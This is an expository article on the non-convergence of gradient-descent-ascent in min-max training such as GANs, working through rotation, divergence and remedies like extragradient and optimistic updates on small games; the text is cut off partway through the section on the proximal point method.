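# Cycling and non-convergence of gradient-descent-ascent in adversarial learning, and the proposed remedies

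## Min-max training and what it means to converge

Gradient-descent-ascent (GDA) is the simplest way to train two sets of parameters, x and y, against each other on one function, f(x, y). One player takes gradient steps in x to lower f, while the other takes gradient steps in y to raise it. Researchers train generative adversarial networks (GANs) this way, and the same kind of min-max problem occurs in game theory, robust control and constrained optimization.

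Gradient descent on a single function usually makes steady downhill progress if the steps are small. GDA has no such guarantee, because each player's step changes the other's gradient. The two players can circle the solution without getting any closer, or spiral away from it, even on a function as simple as f(x, y) = xy. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) traces the conventional wisdom about this failure back to the 1970s. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, such as look-ahead steps, momentum, unequal learning rates and extra penalty terms. Comparing them requires care, because different researchers prove convergence for different points and measure the error in different ways.

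### The problem and the update rule

A min-max problem asks for the x that minimizes and the y that maximizes the same function f(x, y). The usual notion of a solution is a saddle point, a pair (a, b) at which neither player can gain by changing only its own variable:

f(a, y) ≤ f(a, b) ≤ f(x, b) for every x and every y.

A stationary point meets the weaker condition that both gradients, ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂y, are zero, so neither player has an improving direction to first order. When f is smooth and x and y are unrestricted, every saddle point is stationary, but a stationary point need not be a saddle point. For example, y² − x² has a stationary point at the origin, where each player's choice is the worst possible given the other's.

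The two notions coincide when f is convex-concave, meaning convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The function is strongly convex-strongly concave if, for some μ > 0, its second derivative is at least μ in every x direction and at most −μ in every y direction. The game xy is convex-concave because it is linear in each variable, but it has no curvature in either variable, so it is not strongly convex-strongly concave. Games of the form x'By, where B is a matrix, share this property and are called bilinear games. Games between neural networks are generally not convex-concave.

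Simultaneous GDA computes both gradients at the old point. With learning rates α and β, and a plus sign marking the new values, the update is

x⁺ = x − α ∂f/∂x (x, y),  y⁺ = y + β ∂f/∂y (x, y).

Alternating GDA lets the second player see the first player's move. The line for x stays the same, and the line for y becomes

y⁺ = y + β ∂f/∂y (x⁺, y).

When f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous updates spiral outwards, while alternating updates circle at a bounded distance from the origin. As the step size shrinks towards zero, both approach the same continuous-time flow, dx/dt = −∂f/∂x and dy/dt = ∂f/∂y, which is easier to analyze and is the starting point for many of the proofs.

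Two examples in Seung (2019), *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*, show how much convergence depends on curvature. The flow for (x² − y²)/2 takes every starting point to the origin, while the flow for xy takes every starting point except the origin around a loop forever. The graphs of the two functions are the same surface rotated by 45 degrees, so the difference comes from which directions each player controls.

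### GANs and actor-critic methods

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the setting that made the problem famous. A generator G turns random noise into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator D takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The generator minimizes, and the discriminator maximizes,

V(D, G) = E[log D(real sample)] + E[log(1 − D(G(noise)))],

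where E stands for an average. In the notation above, x is the generator's weights and y the discriminator's. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_gen), the share of the real density in the total at each point. Putting that back into V leaves −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. At the solution, then, the generator reproduces the data, the discriminator answers 1/2 to everything, and V equals −log 4, about −1.386. The training procedure takes k discriminator steps for each generator step; the original experiments used k = 1, the cheapest choice.

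Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that this procedure converges, but under assumptions that training in practice doesn't meet. The proof lets the discriminator reach its optimum at every step and updates the generator's distribution directly, which makes the problem convex. Real training updates network weights, and the problem is not convex in those. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor samples with high confidence, so log(1 − D) goes flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. Practitioners therefore often have the generator maximize log D(G(noise)) instead. This "non-saturating" loss keeps the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients, but the game is no longer zero-sum. No single f(x, y) describes both players' objectives, so theorems about min-max problems don't automatically cover the GANs that people train.

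Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning are a looser fit. The actor is the policy, the rule that picks actions. The critic learns to estimate the policy's value, the discounted reward to expect after a given action in a given state. It adjusts its estimate to match the reward received plus its own discounted estimate one step later, and the actor shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) puts both this pair and the GAN into a two-level form, in which one model optimizes its loss given the other model's optimum. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) describes actor-critic learning the same way, as a Stackelberg game, where a leader moves in anticipation of a follower's best response. But the actor and the critic usually have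 different objectives, and Pfau and Vinyals call them complementary, not opposed. They recover a true GAN only in a contrived environment where the actor has no influence on the reward. GAN-like trouble arises when the actor follows the critic's estimate itself, whereas some methods use the critic only to reduce noise in the policy gradient, so a poor critic does little harm.

### How a run can end

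Most people monitor training with a loss curve, a plot of f against the number of steps, but in a two-player game this curve is poor evidence of convergence. If a run converges, the curve should settle at the value of f at the solution, perhaps after some oscillations that die out, but it need not fall on the way there, since one player is pushing f up. For example, if GDA starts at the point (1, 1) on (x² − y²)/2 with equal learning rates, the loss is exactly zero at every step, even though both players are still moving towards the origin.

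A closed orbit is one of a continuous family of loops, and the starting point determines which one the players follow. For the loss xy, Goodfellow (2017) shows in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the flow traces a circle whose radius r is the initial distance from the solution. The loss is then a sine wave between −r²/2 and r²/2, with two full periods per lap, centred on the correct value of zero. Smoothing the loss curve over enough laps therefore produces a flat line at zero.

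A limit cycle is an isolated loop, and an attracting one draws in nearby trajectories. Its loss curve oscillates steadily, as it does on a closed orbit, so a single run may not distinguish the two. Two runs started at different distances from the equilibrium can. Near an attracting limit cycle, both end up oscillating with the same amplitude, whereas on closed orbits the run that started further out generally keeps the larger amplitude. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, Shugart and Altschuler call the loops of alternating GDA on xy limit cycles, although the starting point determines the size of the loop.

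In the rotating case, divergence appears as growing oscillations. Bounds on the parameters can hide this growth. If x and y must stay inside a box, the outward spiral reaches the edge and keeps circulating there. *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics* (Holding and Lestas, 2017) showed that when the flow on a convex-concave function fails to converge, arbitrarily small random disturbances can give its position an unbounded variance. GAN training estimates its gradients from small random batches of data, so we probably shouldn't expect a closed orbit in practice.

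The remaining outcome is convergence to a wrong point, even though the loss curve looks perfect. For example, with small equal steps, GDA on f(x, y) = 1.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y² converges to the origin. With x at 0 the function is 0.5y², so the maximizing player is at the minimum of its own payoff and could gain by moving in either direction. More generally, Seung proved that bounded trajectories of the flow converge to a steady state if the steady states are isolated and f curves upwards more strongly in x than in y across the whole domain, even if f is not concave in y.

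For a GAN with the original loss, V should plateau at −log 4. Reaching this value is only a partial check on convergence, because a discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for every sample gives the same value, however bad the generator is.

Mode collapse is a separate failure that people often confuse with these. The generator produces too little variety because it maps many different noise inputs to the same or nearly the same output. According to Goodfellow's tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing different views of the same dog. Mode collapse concerns what the generator produces at a given moment, whereas non-convergence concerns the path of the parameters over time. The two can occur together. In one well-known experiment with a mixture of Gaussian clusters, the generator covered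 a single cluster at a time and jumped to another whenever the discriminator had learned to reject the current one.

Goodfellow's tutorial describes mode collapse as probably the most common harmful form of non-convergence, but it also gives an explanation that doesn't involve cycling. If training behaves as though the discriminator were fixed first and the generator then optimized against it, the generator does best by producing only the point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. A generator could converge to this output, so a method that stops the cycling doesn't necessarily restore the missing variety.

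### Which point, and which error

A convergence theorem may concern the last iterate (the final point), the best iterate (the point with the smallest error so far) or the average iterate (the mean of all points). On the objective xy, the flow circles the solution at a constant distance r, but its average position after a time T lies within 2r/T of the solution. An average-iterate guarantee can therefore hold for a method that cycles forever.

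In a convex-concave problem, averaging the iterates is a good way to compute an answer. It is nearly useless for a GAN, because the average of many sets of network weights need not be a sensible network, even if each set was. Shugart and Altschuler single out GAN training as the case where averaged iterates produce nonsensical models. Best-iterate guarantees avoid this problem, since they concern a point that the method actually visited. Using one requires measuring the error during the run and saving the best point, and the guarantee doesn't rule out the run moving away from that point afterwards. A last-iterate guarantee implies a best-iterate one in the same measure of error, but not conversely.

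The measure of error matters as much. Distance to the nearest solution is the most demanding common measure. If f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, then the gradient norm is at most L times the distance to a solution. A small distance therefore implies a small gradient, but the converse is false. On the very flat function 0.0005(x² − y²), the gradient at (1, 0) has norm only 0.001, although the point is one unit from the saddle point. Shugart and Altschuler note that no algorithm can have a meaningful rate for distance over arbitrarily flat quadratics, which is why general convex-concave results tend to use the gradient. (Many of them bound its square, so an error of ε corresponds to a gradient norm of √ε.) Outside the convex-concave class, a zero gradient guarantees only that a point is stationary, which is also true of the wrong point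 in the earlier example.

The third measure is the duality gap, max f(x, y') − min f(x', y), with the maximum over y' and the minimum over x'. It is the best value the maximizing player could reach against the current x, minus the best value the minimizing player could reach against the current y. In a game, this is the total that the two players could gain by deviating. For f(x, y) = xy with both variables between −1 and 1, the gap is |x| + |y|. Without those bounds, it is infinite everywhere except at the solution, so researchers mostly use it for constrained problems or restrict the range of deviations.

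### From constrained optimization to GANs

The dynamics are much older than their use in training neural networks. The economists Arrow and Hurwicz described them in a 1951 RAND Corporation paper, *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima*, and again in *Gradient Methods for Constrained Maxima* (1956). Later authors usually cite the 1958 book that the two wrote with Hirofumi Uzawa, *Studies in Linear and Non-Linear Programming*. The main application was constrained optimization, where f is the Lagrangian, x holds the quantities to choose, and y holds the multipliers, which act as prices on the constraints. Arrow and Hurwicz also proposed the flow as a simple model of how two agents adjust their actions when they play a game repeatedly.

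The first convergence theorem, due to Kose and Uzawa in the 1950s, requires f to be strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y. The flow then converges to the saddle point, if one exists, because the distance to it keeps shrinking. Holding and Lestas recover from a more general result that strictness for one of the two players is enough. Without strictness for either player, the distance still never grows, but it may stay constant, so the flow can oscillate.

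Lagrangians are an awkward case for such theorems because they are linear in the multipliers and, in linear programming, also in x. Korpelevich (1976) stated in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems* that, except in degenerate cases, the gradient method does not converge on bilinear functions, whatever the step length. This ruled out plain GDA for linear programs and matrix games, two of its most natural uses. Korpelevich's method takes a trial step first and then uses the gradient found there. Nemirovski and Yudin (1978) kept the gradient method and proved in *Cesari convergence of the gradient method of approximating saddle points* that the average of its iterates converges.

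GANs reopened the question of whether GDA converges, and averaging could not settle it for them. In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow ranked non-convergence as the largest problem facing GAN researchers and reported that GANs often seemed to oscillate from generating one kind of sample to another without reaching an equilibrium. At the time, there was no theoretical argument about whether GDA on the weights of deep networks should converge.

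## Why the updates rotate: exact calculations on small games

The game f(x, y) = xy is simple enough to work out every step of GDA by hand. Its only saddle point is the origin. The gradient in x is y and the gradient in y is x, so the continuous-time flow is

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x.

At the point (1, 0), for example, the velocity is (0, 1). The velocity is always at right angles to the line from the solution at the origin. The squared distance x² + y² therefore changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so every trajectory is a circle. One lap takes 2π units of time at any radius. Each player responds correctly to the other's current position, but the other player has moved by the time the response takes effect.

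*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that these are the equations of a frictionless mechanical system, such as a weight on an ideal spring. Such a system conserves energy, which here is half the squared distance.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Simultaneous GDA with step size h replaces the flow by

x⁺ = x − hy,  y⁺ = y + hx.

If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving

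(x⁺)² + (y⁺)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The distance from the origin therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) at every step. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The flow follows the circle, but a discrete step follows the tangent, which leads out of the circle.

With h = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 100 steps, or about a lap and a half, it is 1.64 times its initial value. A smaller step slows the growth without stopping it. The distance grows by about 37% per lap with h = 0.1 and by about 3% per lap with h = 0.01, where a lap takes about ten times as many steps. If the step size decays fast enough during the run, the distance levels off, but always above its initial value, because every step increases it.

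In alternating GDA, the second player uses the new x:

x⁺ = x − hy,  y⁺ = y + hx⁺.

The first line changes x² by −hy(x + x⁺), and the second changes y² by hx⁺(y + y⁺). Adding the two changes gives hx⁺y⁺ − hxy, so the quantity

x² + y² − hxy

is the same after every step. For h below 2, the points where it takes a given value form an ellipse around the origin, and the players stay on that ellipse forever. With h = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the distance from the origin varies by only about 5%.

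The difference between alternating and simultaneous GDA is easiest to see with a very large step size, h = 1. Starting at (1, 0), alternating GDA moves through (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0) on the sixth step. Six steps of simultaneous GDA from the same starting point lead to (0, −8).

Alternating and simultaneous GDA also differ in their effect on area. Each half of an alternating step slides points parallel to one axis by an amount that depends only on the other coordinate, which changes the shape of a set of points but keeps its area. Bailey and colleagues show this with a cat-shaped set of starting points, which alternating GDA distorts and simultaneous GDA enlarges. A method that preserves area can't shrink a region of starting points to the origin, so alternating GDA doesn't converge on the game xy, however small the step.

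### Unequal step sizes

Perhaps the players circle because they learn at the same speed. To test this, give x the step size a and y the step size b. One simultaneous step then multiplies the vector (x, y) by the matrix

[ 1  −a ]
[ b   1 ]

whose determinant is 1 + ab. The determinant is the factor by which the step multiplies areas. It exceeds 1 whenever a and b are both positive, so every step inflates the set of possible positions, and no ratio of a to b changes that.

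With unequal step sizes, the update on this game is still ordinary simultaneous GDA in the rescaled variables x/√a and y/√b, with the single step size √(ab). The quantity x²/a + y²/b therefore grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every step. Reducing one player's step size has the same effect on the growth rate as reducing both by a smaller factor.

The determinant argument also covers step sizes that vary over time, because determinants multiply. As Shugart and Altschuler note, no schedule of non-negative steps can converge on xy. Giving both players the same step h at each update fails even if h is sometimes negative, since the determinant is then 1 + h². Constant steps a and b of opposite signs shrink areas, but the matrix then has real eigenvalues 1 ± √|ab|. The larger exceeds 1, so the players diverge along one direction while they approach the origin along another.

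For alternating GDA with unequal steps, the conserved quantity is x²/a + y²/b − xy. Its level curves are ellipses if √(ab) is below 2. At exactly 2 they are pairs of parallel lines, although Bailey and colleagues state the condition for ellipses as "at most 2". With a = b = 2, the players go from (1, 0) to (1, 2), (−3, −4), (5, 6) and continue outwards.

These results carry over to any bilinear game x'By. Rotating each player's coordinates using the singular value decomposition of B splits the game into separate games σuv, where the singular value σ measures how strongly that pair of coordinates interacts. Each step of simultaneous GDA with step size h multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium in each pair by 1 + h²σ², so the pair with the largest σ spirals away fastest. Alternating GDA with step sizes a and b stays bounded if √(ab) times the largest singular value is below 2.

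### Contraction and rotation

Most games have some curvature as well as interaction. Near a stationary point, the standard way to analyze them is to replace the flow by its linear approximation. Let z be a small displacement from the stationary point. The flow then obeys dz/dt = Jz, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of partial derivatives of the velocity. With one variable per player, and subscripts for second derivatives of f,

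J = [ −f_xx  −f_xy ]
  [  f_xy   f_yy ].

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when we swap rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. Here the symmetric part has −f_xx and f_yy on its diagonal, which come from the curvature of f in each player's own variable. The antisymmetric part contains −f_xy and f_xy, which measure the interaction between the players.

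The two parts have different effects on the distance to the stationary point. Its square changes at the rate

−2 f_xx x² + 2 f_yy y²,

where x and y now stand for the two components of the displacement. The interaction terms have cancelled, just as they did for xy. The symmetric part alone moves the players closer or further away at any given moment, and the antisymmetric part only turns them. If f curves upwards in x and downwards in y, both terms are negative and the distance shrinks.

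Letcher and colleagues prove that this split works for any number of players with any smooth losses. The two flows that Seung compared are its extreme cases. For (x² − y²)/2 the antisymmetric part is zero, and for xy the symmetric part is zero.

Ordinary minimization never has the rotating part because its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives of one function, which is always symmetric. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) stress in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that the joint gradient flow of several players, each with their own loss, can have periodic orbits, which the gradient flow of a single function cannot.

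The long-run behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of J. With a pair of complex eigenvalues −p ± iq, the displacement rotates at q radians per unit of time while its size changes like e^(−pt). If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, nearby trajectories converge to the stationary point exponentially fast. If some real part is positive, almost all of them leave. On xy the eigenvalues are ±i, so their real part is zero. In general, this borderline case is inconclusive, because the terms omitted from the linear approximation can make the flow converge or diverge.

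The real parts of the eigenvalues can be negative even if the symmetric part doesn't shrink every displacement, because rotation mixes the two players' errors. For example, f = (m/2)x² + xy has curvature only in x. A displacement in y alone doesn't shrink at first, but the rotation turns it into a displacement in x, which the curvature shrinks. For m below 2, both eigenvalues have real part −m/2, half the value when both players have curvature m. This is the simplest case of the result that strictness for one player is enough for the flow to converge.

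The same mixing explains the wrong-point example, f = 1.5x² + 2xy + 0.5y². The maximizing player's own curvature pushes y away from the origin, since f_yy = 1. But the interaction transfers y's error to x, where it shrinks faster than it grows in y. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the flow still converges to the origin. The eigenvalues show whether the flow converges to a point, but checking whether that point solves the game also requires the signs of f_xx and f_yy.

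### How small the step must be

A discrete step adds a second condition. Simultaneous GDA turns the displacement z into z + hJz, so an eigenvalue −p ± iq of J becomes 1 − hp ± ihq. The squared length of this complex number is

(1 − hp)² + h²q² = 1 − 2hp + h²(p² + q²),

and the displacement shrinks if this is below 1. That requires

h < 2p/(p² + q²).

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived this limit and applied it to GAN training. The step size has to satisfy the limit for every eigenvalue of J, so the lowest limit determines the largest usable step.

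In the formula, the contraction term, 2hp, is proportional to the step size, while the outward drift along the tangent, h²(p² + q²), is proportional to its square. If p is positive, contraction therefore exceeds the drift when the step is small enough. On xy, p is zero, so there is no contraction to offset the drift at any step size.

Adding a little curvature to xy puts numbers on this. Take

f(x, y) = (m/2)x² + xy − (m/2)y².

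The eigenvalues are −m ± i, so the updates converge only if the step size is below 2m/(m² + 1). Convergence is fastest at half that limit. The table compares four values of m.

| Curvature m | Step size must be below | Distance after 100 steps with h = 0.1, starting from 1 | Steps to halve the distance at the best step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no step works | 1.64 | never |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 1.49 | about 13,900 |
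| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.61 | about 140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00005 | 2 |

The flow converges for all three positive values of m, but GDA with h = 0.1 still diverges when m is 0.01. Reducing the curvature tenfold makes the largest usable step about ten times smaller. It also makes the contraction from a step of any given size ten times weaker. Together, these effects mean that halving the distance takes about a hundred times as many steps.

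The interaction term causes nearly all of this restriction on step size. If we remove the xy term, the limits for m = 0.1 and m = 0.01 rise to 20 and 200, and a step of size 1/m lands exactly on the saddle point. Mescheder and colleagues found that, for a fixed contraction rate p, the largest usable step shrinks as the inverse square of q/p. When rotation dominates, the step must be small to keep the players from spiralling outwards, even though the curvature alone would allow a far larger one.

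The argument extends beyond quadratic games. Suppose that f is strongly convex-strongly concave with constant μ, and that its gradient is L-smooth. Strong convexity-concavity makes the velocity point inwards: its component towards the saddle point is at least μ times the distance to it. Smoothness limits the length of the velocity to L times the distance. Each simultaneous step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most

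1 − 2hμ + h²L².

This is below 1 for every h below 2μ/L², wherever the players start. Strong convexity-concavity thus restores convergence of the last iterate, even in the most demanding measure of error. At the best step size, μ/L², the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows like (L/μ)², compared with L/μ for gradient descent on a single strongly convex function. The bound is exact for the game in the table, where μ = m and L² = 1 + m², so the general limit on h cannot be raised.

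There is some evidence that GANs operate where rotation dominates. Mescheder and colleagues trained a small GAN on points from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring and computed the eigenvalues of J. Near the equilibrium, most of the eigenvalues had real parts very close to zero.

In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (2020), Grimmer, Lu and colleagues trained a very simple GAN on CIFAR-10 photographs and found the same patterns as in the small games. The discriminator applies a logistic function to a weighted sum of the pixels, and the generator adds a learned shift to random noise. With a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten samples, simultaneous GDA spiralled outwards from a stationary point near the origin, while alternating GDA cycled around it.

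They then added the penalty (α/2)‖x‖² − (α/2)‖y‖², which gives both players extra curvature, as m does in the table. As α increased, simultaneous GDA went from diverging to following an attracting limit cycle, which shrank to a point between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6. The stationary point of this GAN was already near the origin, where the penalty's gradient is zero. In a game whose solution is elsewhere, the same penalty would move the solution as well as stabilize it.

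To explain the drift, Grimmer and colleagues replace the usual flow with a more accurate one that includes terms proportional to the step size h. For the game in the table, the new flow's condition for convergence is m + (h/2)(m² − 1) > 0. The −1 comes from the interaction, and its weight grows with h. For m = 0.1, the condition limits h to below 0.202, close to the exact limit of 0.198.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

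On xy, each player has one variable and the trajectories are circles. With more variables, the trajectories can be far more complicated and still fail to converge. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved this for two-player zero-sum games in which each player chooses probabilities for a finite list of actions.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected payoff is 4(p − ½)(q − ½). Apart from scale, this is the game xy with its solution moved to (½, ½).

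The theorem covers a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader", in continuous time. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far, then plays the mix of actions that maximizes the total minus a penalty. The penalty prevents abrupt switches to a single action. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient play that keeps the probabilities valid, and an entropy penalty gives the multiplicative weights method. The players may use different penalties.

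If the game has an interior equilibrium, where both players use every action with positive probability, almost every trajectory is recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A recurrent trajectory cannot converge unless it starts at an equilibrium.

The proof uses two properties that the flow on xy also has. First, the flow preserves volume when we describe the players by the differences between their running totals. An action's payoff depends on the opponent's choices and not on the player's own, so no self-correcting term compresses a set of starting points. Second, the flow conserves a quantity that is analogous to x² + y² and keeps these differences bounded.

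A theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 then implies that some trajectories starting in any small region return to it. If we follow the region at regular intervals, its successive images all have the same volume and lie in a bounded space, so two of them must overlap. Running the flow backwards shows that a later image overlaps the original region. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, trace both properties to the same mechanical analogy as for xy, since systems that conserve energy in this way always preserve volume.

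A recurrent trajectory may never repeat exactly. In the game x₁y₁ + √2 x₂y₂, the pair (x₂, y₂) circles the origin √2 times as fast as (x₁, y₁). Because √2 is irrational, the two pairs never return to their starting points at the same moment, though they come arbitrarily close to doing so.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero, and the players then cycle among the remaining actions. In rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that loses to the other three, the players would drop the fourth action and keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that convergence is possible only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which each player uses a single action.

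These results are for continuous time, and whether they hold in discrete time depends on the update rule. Bailey and colleagues used the same two properties to prove that alternating GDA is recurrent on unconstrained bilinear games when the step sizes keep the players' strategies bounded. Simultaneous GDA has neither property, and its iterates spiral outward.

### Why averages can converge

A short calculation on xy shows how the average position can approach the solution while the players keep circling. Every update of x subtracts h times the current y, so after T steps the sum of all the y values is (x₀ − x_T)/h. Their average is

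(x₀ − x_T)/(hT),

and a similar formula holds for the average of x. The average therefore depends only on where the players started and where they are now. If they stay bounded, it goes to zero like 1/T. Under alternating GDA with h = 0.1, starting from distance 1, the average is within about 0.2 of the origin after 100 steps and within about 0.02 after 1,000.

The iterates of simultaneous GDA don't stay bounded, and *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that their average diverges too. The average's divergence can take many steps to become visible. In the same example, the average is about 0.26 from the origin after 100 steps, while the players' current iterate is 1.64 away. After 1,000 steps, the average is about 1.45 away and its distance is growing exponentially.

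The general theorem requires f to be convex-concave and the gradients to be bounded, typically because the players must stay inside a bounded set. Let G be the largest length of the gradient and D the largest distance from the starting point to any point of the set. Write x̄ and ȳ for the average iterates. For any alternative choices x' and y', convexity in x and concavity in y give

f(x̄, y') − f(x', ȳ) ≤ the average over t of [ f(x_t, y') − f(x', y_t) ].

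The maximum of the left side over y' and x' is the duality gap of the averages. To bound the right side, consider how the squared distance to (x', y') changes during one step. It falls by at least 2h times the bracket, apart from an error of at most h²G². Since a squared distance can't fall below zero, adding up T steps shows that the average bracket is at most

D²/(2hT) + hG²/2.

Choosing h = D/(G√T) makes this bound DG/√T, so the duality gap of the average goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, provided the step size shrinks accordingly. The iterates themselves need not converge, because the proof uses only their distances to a fixed comparison point.

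Each player's part of this guarantee holds against any opponent. A player's regret is their total loss minus what the best fixed choice would have lost in hindsight. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a bound on gradient descent's regret that grows like √T for any losses with bounded gradients. Adding the two players' regrets and dividing by T gives the same 1/√T rate for the duality gap. But low regret is not evidence of convergence, because, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out, convergent, recurrent and even chaotic play can have equally strong regret guarantees.

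The boundedness condition is essential for plain simultaneous GDA, because without it the average can diverge, as it does on xy. *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization* (2024) relaxes the condition by adding regularization terms to the method. These offset the large terms that distant iterates produce, and the averaging inequality stays the same.

Alternation can also improve the convergence rate. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that the duality gap of the average iterate shrinks like 1/T when the players alternate with a small constant step and the game has an interior equilibrium. The known rate for simultaneous updates is 1/√T. This is the first proof that alternation improves on simultaneous GDA when the players must choose probabilities. For games without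 an interior equilibrium, the paper proves the 1/T rate only locally, but numerical worst-case calculations for runs of 5 to 50 steps suggest that the faster rate may hold more widely.

The guarantee fails for neural networks at the first inequality, which requires the loss at the average of several points to be no higher than the average of their losses. This may not hold because network losses aren't convex in the weights. For example, if a model multiplies its input by the product of two weights, uv, and the correct product is 1, then the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Larger networks have the same problem, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output, and averaging the two versions generally gives a different network. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that averaging a GAN's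 weights will help, though it may in practice.

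## Proofs for extragradient and optimistic updates

On the game xy, GDA spirals outwards because each step is tangent to a circle around the saddle point. Extragradient replaces the current gradient with the gradient at a point slightly further ahead, and optimistic GDA uses an estimate of that gradient. With either method, if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, the last iterate converges in every smooth convex-concave game that has a saddle point.

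Let z = (x, y), and let v(z) be the velocity of the flow, with components −∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂y. Simultaneous GDA is then z⁺ = z + hv(z).

### Extragradient

Korpelevich's method from 1976 computes two gradients per step. The players first take an ordinary GDA step to a trial point,

z̃ = z + hv(z).

They compute the gradient there, return to z, and apply the new gradient from z:

z⁺ = z + hv(z̃).

For example, with h = 0.5 on xy, players starting at (1, 0) have velocity (0, 1), so the trial point is (1, 0.5). The velocity there is (−0.5, 1), which points partly inwards. Applying it from (1, 0) takes the players to (0.75, 0.5), about 0.90 from the origin. Plain GDA would have moved them to the trial point, about 1.12 from the origin.

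For a general starting point, substituting the trial point into the update gives

x⁺ = (1 − h²)x − hy,  y⁺ = (1 − h²)y + hx.

If we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance from the origin is multiplied by

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴.

This is below 1 for every h between 0 and 1. With h = 0.1, the distance falls to about 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps, whereas simultaneous GDA increases it to 1.64. Comparing by steps slightly favors extragradient, because each of its steps computes two gradients. With 100 gradients, it reduces the distance to 0.78 of its initial value.

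In a larger bilinear game, the same formula holds for each pair of coordinates, with h replaced by hσ, where σ is the pair's singular value. When the step size is small, the pairs with the smallest singular values converge most slowly.

### Optimistic GDA

Popov found a way to avoid the second gradient in 1980. His method still keeps a main point and a trial point, but it builds each new trial point from the gradient at the previous one:

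z̃ₖ₊₁ = zₖ + hv(z̃ₖ),  zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + hv(z̃ₖ₊₁).

Every gradient therefore serves twice. It moves the main point, and then it stands in for the gradient that extragradient would have computed at that main point. As Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel show in *Extragradient Method* (2021), eliminating the main points leaves a rule for the trial points alone:

z̃ₖ₊₁ = z̃ₖ + 2hv(z̃ₖ) − hv(z̃ₖ₋₁).

In optimistic GDA with step size h, the minimizing player subtracts 2h times the current gradient and adds back h times the previous one, and the maximizing player does the same with the signs reversed. Twice the current gradient minus the previous one equals the current gradient plus its latest change, so each player in effect predicts that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did.

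Rakhlin and Sridharan developed the idea in 2013 for online learning, under the name optimistic mirror descent. In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues applied it to GANs and also tried an optimistic version of the Adam optimizer. They reasoned that an opponent that also uses a stable learning rule is fairly predictable from one step to the next.

On xy, the long-run behaviour again follows from a short calculation. For h up to 1/2, the squared distance eventually shrinks at each step by the factor

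(1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2,

which is about 0.99 for h = 0.1. If the very first step is an ordinary GDA step, since there is no earlier gradient to use, the distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 of its initial value. Optimistic GDA gets there with half as many gradients as extragradient, but it tolerates smaller steps only. It stops converging at h = 1/√3, or about 0.58, compared with 1 for extragradient.

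### The proximal point method

Both methods approximate an older algorithm, the proximal point method, which Martinet introduced in 1970 and Rockafellar analyzed in 1976. It uses the gradient at the point it is about to reach:

z⁺ = z + hv(z⁺).

The unknown z⁺ appears on both sides, so every step requires solving an equation. For a neural network, that would usually take far more computation than a gradient step.

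The proximal point method converges on xy for every positive step size h. Going backwards from z⁺ to z is a GDA step with the velocity reversed, so it multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1 + h², the same factor that makes GDA diverge. The forward step therefore divides the squared distance by 1 + h².

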